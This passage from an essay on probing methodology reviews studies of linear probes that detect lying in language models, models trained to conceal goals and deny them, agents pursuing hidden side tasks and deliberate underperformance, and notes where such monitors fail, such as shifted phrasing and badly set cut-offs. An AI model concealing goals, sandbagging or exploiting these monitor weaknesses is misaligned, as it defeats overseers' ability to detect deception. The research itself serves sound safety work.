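Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes:

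similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √( (w_A·Σw_A) (w_B·Σw_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the probes trained on the old and new domains, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, so a probe transfers well if it ranks new examples much as a probe trained on the new domain would. Because computing w_B requires labels from the new domain, the measure can explain why a probe failed to transfer but can't replace testing the probe on that domain.

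Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on 2,000 answers that Gemma 3 models gave to factual questions after a system prompt told them to answer honestly or falsely. On held-out answers from the same dataset, the probes scored at least 0.998. When the 27-billion-parameter model answered in other styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, the average score fell to 0.485. Kumar then added training examples in four of these styles and presents the resulting score of 0.983 on four others as a recovery. But the second experiment also used a different layer, where the original probe already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles. More varied data therefore raised the score by about 0.06, and the change of layer probably accounts for most of the rest of the recovery.

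Kumar also checked whether the model had lied. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, it had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes flagged these as deceptive as easily as they flagged the real lies, so they had learned to recognize the instruction to lie. Two thousand more examples with the same kind of prompt would not have changed what the probes detected.

In the best-known study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and the figure fell to 73.2%. They then tested the method on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The median balanced accuracy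 (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the original models when prompted to lie. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the cut-off was part of the problem here too. More varied training data from Natarajan and colleagues didn't help, changing the median from 0.84 to 0.81 across the models tested.

The strongest evidence that more data helps comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset has 163,016 conversations in 28 families, such as deception games and false answers to follow-up questions. The researchers trained probes on between about 3,000 and 153,000 conversations, always with the same share from each family, and tested them on agents secretly pursuing a side task. The probes kept improving up to the largest training set, although nothing in the training data closely resembled these tasks.

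The families were already varied, and the researchers had balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages, so adding conversations could not strengthen those cues. Under these conditions, more examples of the same kinds can evidently improve performance on new tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether new families would have helped more, because the number of families stayed at 28.

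The probes also did better than earlier ones on models trained to conceal a goal. On seven models from Cooney and colleagues and one new one, AUROC was at least 0.90 for five, between 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more flexible probe that reads several layers and many tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed to the dataset alone. A simple baseline, the model's preference between admitting and denying a lie, did about as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908.

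In two smaller studies, the benefit depended on how much the test data differed from the training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts how likely a model is to answer correctly. Training on trivia and arithmetic together helped with other trivia and mathematics, but not reliably with broader science exams. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) adds no data and instead restricts the probe to selected directions. This raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one test of deception about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. The study used one model and one training dataset.

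### A different set of features

A probe may rely on the wrong cue because it has the wrong inputs. One alternative is to train it on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognizable concept. A probe trained this way might need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on the wrong cue. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B.

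They compared two toolkits, one with ordinary classifiers on the raw activations and one that added probes on autoencoder features. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and reported its test score. They tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and 19 class ratios from 5% to 95% positive. To test noisy data, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable in that setting, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder features did not improve average performance under any of these conditions.

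On eight test sets that differed from the training data, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French. The experiments on training size used test examples from the same source as the training examples, so they don't show whether more data would have improved results on these eight sets.

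### Decodable and used

Even a probe that works on every kind of text shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. Two models could be identical up to layer 8, but later layers might use the direction that encodes tense to choose verb endings in one model and not use it at all in the other. Any given sentence would produce the same layer 8 activations in both models, so a probe on that layer would get the same score in both, however many sentences the researcher uses.

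Recording the models' outputs as well wouldn't generally show whether the later layers use the direction the researcher found, because they might be using another direction that also varies with tense. To find out, she has to change the activations along the direction she found, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes.

Two papers from 2021 examined the difference between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as tense could not help. Probes could still recover those properties. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not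 correlate with how much removing that property hurt the predictions.

Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a current type of model. Moving the activations along a truth direction specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. But moving them along the general direction, which worked for probing in every domain, slightly worsened its performance.

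The number of training examples still affects intervention experiments, because removing a direction estimated from too few examples leaves some of the signal behind and can make a property the model uses appear unused. More examples make the intervention more accurate, but they can't replace it.

### When decodability is enough

Researchers can legitimately claim that a property can be decoded if they word the claim that way, and sometimes that is all they need to show. For example, a researcher studying whether someone with access to stored activations could recover private information doesn't need to know whether the model uses that information.

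A probe used for monitoring also needs to predict well on the texts it will monitor, whatever the reason it does so. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider out of reach for current methods, is that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors could be one auditing tool among several even if they detect only something correlated with lying. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues support the weak hope. In one set of simulated workplaces, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost.

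This defence makes the choice of test data more important, because "where it is used" is a claim about a distribution of inputs. A probe that relies on phrasing may work until users or attackers phrase things differently. In the template example, testing the probe on 200 ordinary sentences would place its accuracy on such sentences between about 61% and 74%, ruling out the 98.7% suggested by the test on 20,000 template sentences.

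A monitor also needs a cut-off that still works after deployment, which AUROC doesn't measure. For one model in the medical study, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one of their probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden side-task steps than a language model monitor did. However, they set each cut-off using the same test episodes, and in deployment the operator would have to choose the cut-off beforehand.

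## What a comparable probing report would contain

A reader comparing two published probes usually has only the papers to work from. If one paper reports 87% accuracy and the other 84%, the difference could come from the models, the number of training sentences, the test set or the choice of layer. Existing proposals would have papers report some of these details, but none covers everything a reader needs.

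### Proposals from interpretability research

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow for interpretability research in general. Researchers first declare which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, what questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. In the invented study of past tense, the inputs are English sentences, the question is which tense the main verb has, the allowed explanations are linear functions of the activations, and the error is the share of wrong answers. The researchers then report how well the best allowed explanation fits, whether others fit equally well, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with null models such as untrained networks. Finally, they state the scope of the claim. According to the paper, the formal notation is optional, but researchers should take the requirements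 on null models, uncertainty and scope literally.

The workflow doesn't mention the number of examples, although one of its requirements depends on it. The paper calls the error of the best allowed explanation the residual risk. For a probe scored by its loss, that is the floor of the loss-data curve, so

loss at training size n = residual risk + extra loss from having only n examples

A linear probe's score at a single training size combines its residual risk, which is the error that would remain with unlimited data, with the error caused by having too few examples. A researcher who reports that score as the residual risk may mostly be measuring the shortage of examples. She needs scores at several training sizes to separate the two.

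Whitney and colleagues recommend that researchers set up benchmarks that fix the dataset, the loss that counts as success, and the probe. Each model would then be scored by its surplus description length, which would make results from different laboratories directly comparable. But such a benchmark doesn't require laboratories to report confidence intervals or test untrained networks, and if its dataset contains a surface cue, every laboratory's results will have the same flaw.

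### Holmes and FlashHolmes

The closest thing to such a benchmark is Holmes, which tests what language models represent about English. To prepare it, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 probing studies from 2015 to August 2023. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only three models were tested on more than a fifth of the tasks, and only one task, part-of-speech tagging, was used on more than a fifth of the models. Two studies therefore seldom had both a task and a model in common. The review classified studies by task, model and method but not by dataset size, so it doesn't show how often papers leave out the number of examples.

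Holmes applies one kind of linear probe to the last layer of 59 models on 208 datasets. It splits each dataset into 70% training, 10% development and 20% test examples, unless the dataset has its own split, and runs each probe with five random seeds. It also includes control tasks with random labels and a measure based on description length. Holmes fixes the dataset and the probe, as Whitney and colleagues recommend, but does not set a threshold for success. Always using the last layer prevents researchers from picking the best layer, although Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a partial picture of a model.

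Waldis and colleagues cite a low average standard deviation across seeds, 0.02, as evidence that the results are reliable. But where a dataset has a fixed split, all five probes use the same training and test examples, so this figure doesn't include variation between samples. A few datasets were too hard for every model, which they attribute to either too few examples or too complex a phenomenon. A learning curve could help distinguish these explanations, because a probe with too few examples should still be improving at the largest training size.

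Running the full Holmes benchmark takes a lot of compute, so it also has a smaller version, FlashHolmes, which leaves out 18 datasets with restrictive licences and uses 1/32 of the training examples. With 95% probability, a model's overall rank in FlashHolmes differs from its rank in Holmes by at most about 1.5 places. With 1/512 of the training examples, this limit rises to about 2.6 places.

This stability is compatible with the rankings that reversed as training size grew, because the overall rank combines nearly 200 datasets and reversals on individual tasks can cancel out. A single dataset, however, can lose most of its training examples. If Holmes splits the 2,000 sentences of a BLiMP dataset in its usual proportions, it trains on 1,400 of them and FlashHolmes on about 44. A model's score on one task in FlashHolmes is therefore not comparable with its score on that task in Holmes, even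 if its overall rank stays the same.

Researchers nevertheless use FlashHolmes to study individual abilities. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used it to examine what compression does to a model's linguistic abilities. One compression method, GPTQ, stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The paper's detailed results include three tasks about discourse, two of them on bridging, the link between a phrase such as "the door" and a house mentioned earlier. These are the scores for two models with 3 billion parameters:

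| Task | Qwen2.5, full | Qwen2.5, GPTQ | Llama 3.2, full | Llama 3.2, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging (edge) | 0.798 | 0.433 | 0.801 | 0.433 |
| Bridging (sentence) | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.800 | 0.410 |
| Coreference | 0.352 | 0.410 | 0.417 | 0.410 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that GPTQ consistently harms discourse abilities. But after GPTQ, two different models have exactly the same three scores, and in the smaller models of both families the bridging scores stay at about 0.80. These results look more like a fault in the probes or the table than an effect of compression on the models' language abilities.

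One possible fault is a probe that always gives the same answer. Holmes scores classification by macro F1, which averages a score for each class. With two classes, a probe that always names the same class, one that makes up a share p of the test examples, gets

macro F1 = p / (1 + p)

This gives 0.433 if p is 76.4% and 0.410 if p is 69.5%. If the bridging datasets have about those shares, the probes had probably stopped distinguishing the classes at all; otherwise, a copying error becomes more likely. Readers can't check because the results table doesn't give class shares or test sizes. It also has no intervals.

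### Checklists at conferences and journals

Checklists apply to far more papers than any benchmark does. NeurIPS (2021), a large machine learning conference, developed one with input from dozens of researchers. According to *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 checklist had only one line about statistics, on whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. In 2023 the conference added "other information about the statistical significance" as an alternative to error bars. Under more recent guidelines, authors are also asked to say what the error bars cover, such as different train-test splits or starting weights.

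NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that lack a completed checklist without reviewing them. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason, and NeurIPS's examples include error bars that would take too much computing. The items on claims and limitations cover how far the results should generalize and whether the authors tested only a few datasets or made only a few runs.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used for the main conferences on language processing, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist but is more specific about dataset size. It includes questions about the number of examples in each split, even for well-known datasets, and about whether a score is the best of several runs, their average or the result of a single run. REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for sciences that use machine learning, covers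 sample size, overlap between training and test data, uncertainty, and the settings where a finding might not hold.

None of these checklists calls for scores at several training sizes or for baselines trained on the same number of examples. The original NeurIPS question about error bars also works poorly for probes, because with a fixed split, a logistic regression gets the same score for every seed. An author could truthfully answer "yes" and report an error bar of zero.

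### The minimum report

The following list draws on these proposals and on the problems found in earlier experiments. The last column gives each item's source, or what the item follows from if none of the proposals includes it.

| What the paper states | Error it exposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training and test examples | A gap too small for the test set, or probes with very different training sets | ACL Rolling Review; REFORMS |
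| Number of independent groups, such as templates, facts or questions | Intervals that are too narrow because related examples count as separate ones | Miller, for evaluations in general |
| Examples of each class in both sets | A score that a constant answer would also get, or an AUROC that depends on a few examples | Inference from how these scores work |
| Width of the vector that the probe receives | Perfect training accuracy that random labels would also allow | Inference from Cover's theorem |
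| Rule for splitting the data | Near-copies of training examples in the test set | Conneau and colleagues; REFORMS |
| Every configuration tried, and how the researcher chose the layer | A high score that comes from many attempts | Inference from the expected best of many scores |
| Type of probe, and the penalty on large weights | A difference between probes that looks like a difference between models | Whitney and colleagues for the probe; inference for the penalty |
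| Number of seeds, and what each one changes | Repeats that leave the important conditions unchanged | NeurIPS question cited by Recht; the second part is an inference |
| Intervals, and which variation they cover | Luck in the choice of examples | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Scores at several training sizes | A ranking that holds at only one size | Inference from the loss-data curves of Whitney and colleagues |
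| Baselines at the same training sizes | A lead that unequal training sets create or hide | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* for baselines; equal sizes follow from Zhang and Bowman's results |
| Scope of the claim | A result for one kind of text or probe presented as general | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; NeurIPS |
| The answer to each test example, in a public file | Mistakes in the statistics, and gaps that nobody can test afterwards | Inference from McNemar's test |

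Most entries are numbers the researcher already has. The number of independent groups takes more thought because examples can be related in several ways, such as sharing a template, a verb or a source document. The safest choice is to report the number of groups for each of these three and compute the interval from the grouping that makes it widest.

The count of configurations should include everything the researcher varied while looking at scores. Forty layers, three ways of combining tokens and five penalties make 600 configurations. If none of them detected anything and their errors were independent, we would expect the best to score about 65% on 100 balanced test items, compared with 61% for the best of 40 layers. A reader who sees only the best layer can't estimate how much choosing it from all these configurations raised its score.

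A researcher who reports scores at several dataset sizes can conveniently double the size each time, for example 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples. Two papers that follow this scheme will have some sizes in common even if one has ten times as much data. At the smaller sizes, the researcher should average the scores over several random draws and say how many she made.

In stating its scope, a probing report has to specify both the kind of text and whether it claims that the property is decodable or that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a separate type of failure. Its example is a paper that treats linear decodability as evidence that a network computes something.

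Readers can use the file of individual answers to make comparisons that the original researchers never planned. In the results of Oota and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model scores 0.704 on one BLiMP dataset, and a version compressed with AWQ scores 0.643. If there were 400 balanced test sentences and the scores are close to accuracies, this gap would be significant if the two probes disagreed on 15% of the sentences, but not if they disagreed on more than about 39%. Readers can calculate the rate of disagreement from the individual answers, but not from the two averages.

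### The precedent from brain imaging

Brain imaging went through a similar debate about sample size. *Power Shortages Dim Results of Many Neuroimaging Studies* (Askham) describes a 2022 analysis in *Nature* of studies linking differences in brain structure or function to complex behaviour. The median study had about 23 participants, but reproducible results required thousands.

With 23 participants, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4. Detecting a true correlation of 0.1 with 80% power requires about 780 participants, and using a stricter threshold to account for testing many brain regions at once can raise that number into the thousands.

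Researchers in the field responded partly by relying more on large shared datasets, but they did not settle on one required sample size. In a 2023 reply in the same journal, Spisak, Bingel and Wager argued that methods that combine many brain measurements can give replicable results with much smaller samples. A large sample is also not enough by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that research groups have reached different results from the same brain data and the same question. After its own replication crisis, psychology adopted larger samples along with other reforms, such as registering the planned analysis in advance.

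The figure of thousands doesn't transfer to probing, because the sample a probing study needs varies widely with the size of the effect. Twenty test sentences can be enough to show that a probe with 87% accuracy does better than chance, while a one-point gap between two layers can take more than 10,000 to detect. Readers still have to judge the sample against the size of the effect, so they need to know both.

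### Objections to a minimum report

Some probing is exploratory. A researcher tries several properties and layers to find something worth studying, and requiring formal tests at that stage could discourage unusual ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its framework, and NeurIPS (2026) has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. For these reasons, 100 untrained networks shouldn't be required of every pilot. Exploratory papers should still report the number of examples and of configurations tried, because these counts matter most when a researcher has searched widely. A paper can give them in two sentences and call its result a candidate for further testing.

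The resources required are a weaker objection for probes than for most machine learning. Resampling the test set requires no new activations, and Whitney and colleagues provide software that they say constructs loss-data curves in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Untrained networks take more computation because each needs its own activations. Waldis and colleagues report that processing the 70 million tokens of Holmes with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six days of processor time. At that speed, 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens take about three minutes, so 100 untrained networks would take about five hours. For the whole of Holmes they would take 600 days, so a benchmark of that size would have to use fewer networks or fewer datasets. The main expense in most studies is labelling a larger test set, which the minimum report doesn't require because it only shows which conclusions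 the existing test set can support.

More seriously, any common training size favours some models. In Wu and Wei's data, for example, a small training set put small models at an extra disadvantage. Comparing models at a fixed loss doesn't remove the problem, because the ranking can also depend on the loss threshold. Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose a size or threshold, but sometimes no single model is best across the curve.

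The purpose of a comparison sometimes determines what dataset size to use. Whitney and colleagues accept that comparing scores at one size may be reasonable if only a fixed set of data will ever be available. For example, a company that has 500 labelled conversations for a monitor and can't get more should compare probes at 500. But there is no natural dataset size for testing a claim about what language models represent.

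Authors may also fill in any checklist by rote. Recht thinks the original question about error bars is reasonable, since results can vary a lot between runs, but calls the later additions "statistics creep". The risk is real when the expected answer is a "yes" and a section number, and NeurIPS doesn't normally reject a paper for answering "no". A table of counts and scores is harder to fill in without doing the work. It also lets readers find mistakes that the authors missed, as the identical scores after GPTQ show.

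### The claim about past tense, rewritten

The invented study began with the claim that past tense is found in layer 8. Suppose the researcher now adds what was missing. Her 1,000 sentences come from different news articles, no main verb form occurs in both the training and the test set, and all 200 test sentences have different main verb forms. She chose layer 8 before seeing any scores and has tried only one other layer. She has also trained her probe on smaller samples, averaging ten random draws at each size below 800, and has repeated everything for two baselines:

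| Training sentences | Layer 8 | Which words occur | Average of 100 untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| 200 | 80% | 67% | 70% |
| 400 | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| 800 | 87% | 76% | 81% |

Her claim could then read:

> A logistic regression on the last-token activations at layer 8 (width 768) predicts whether the main verb of an English news sentence is in the past or present tense. After training on 800 sentences, half of each kind, it correctly classifies 174 of 200 balanced test sentences (87%). The 95% interval, from 82% to 91%, accounts for the sampling of test sentences but not of training sentences. The penalty on large weights was chosen by cross-validation within the training set. The same probe averages 81% on 100 untrained networks, three of which reach 87% (p = 0.04). Accuracy is still rising at 800 training sentences. Layer 4, the only other layer tried,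 scores 84%, and the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +8 points, so the data don't show which layer is better. They also don't show whether the model uses this information or whether the probe works on other kinds of text.

This is much longer than the original, but an abstract could keep the first two sentences and the comparison with untrained networks. Unlike the 87% score alone, the table also shows that the lead over untrained networks shrinks from ten points to six as the training set grows, while layer 8 needs only about a quarter as many sentences to reach 80%.

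Suppose a second laboratory probes a wider model for tense and reports 91%, four points above the first study. Its probe had 6,400 training sentences, and the laboratory's own table gives 85% at 800, the number used in the first study. The entire lead may therefore come from the larger training set. To find out, the second laboratory can train its probe on the first study's 800 sentences, run it on the same 200 test sentences, and compare the answers one by one with the published file. If the two probes disagree on 15% of the sentences, 200 test sentences would be too few to detect a three-point gap reliably, and the laboratories would need to label about 1,100 more.
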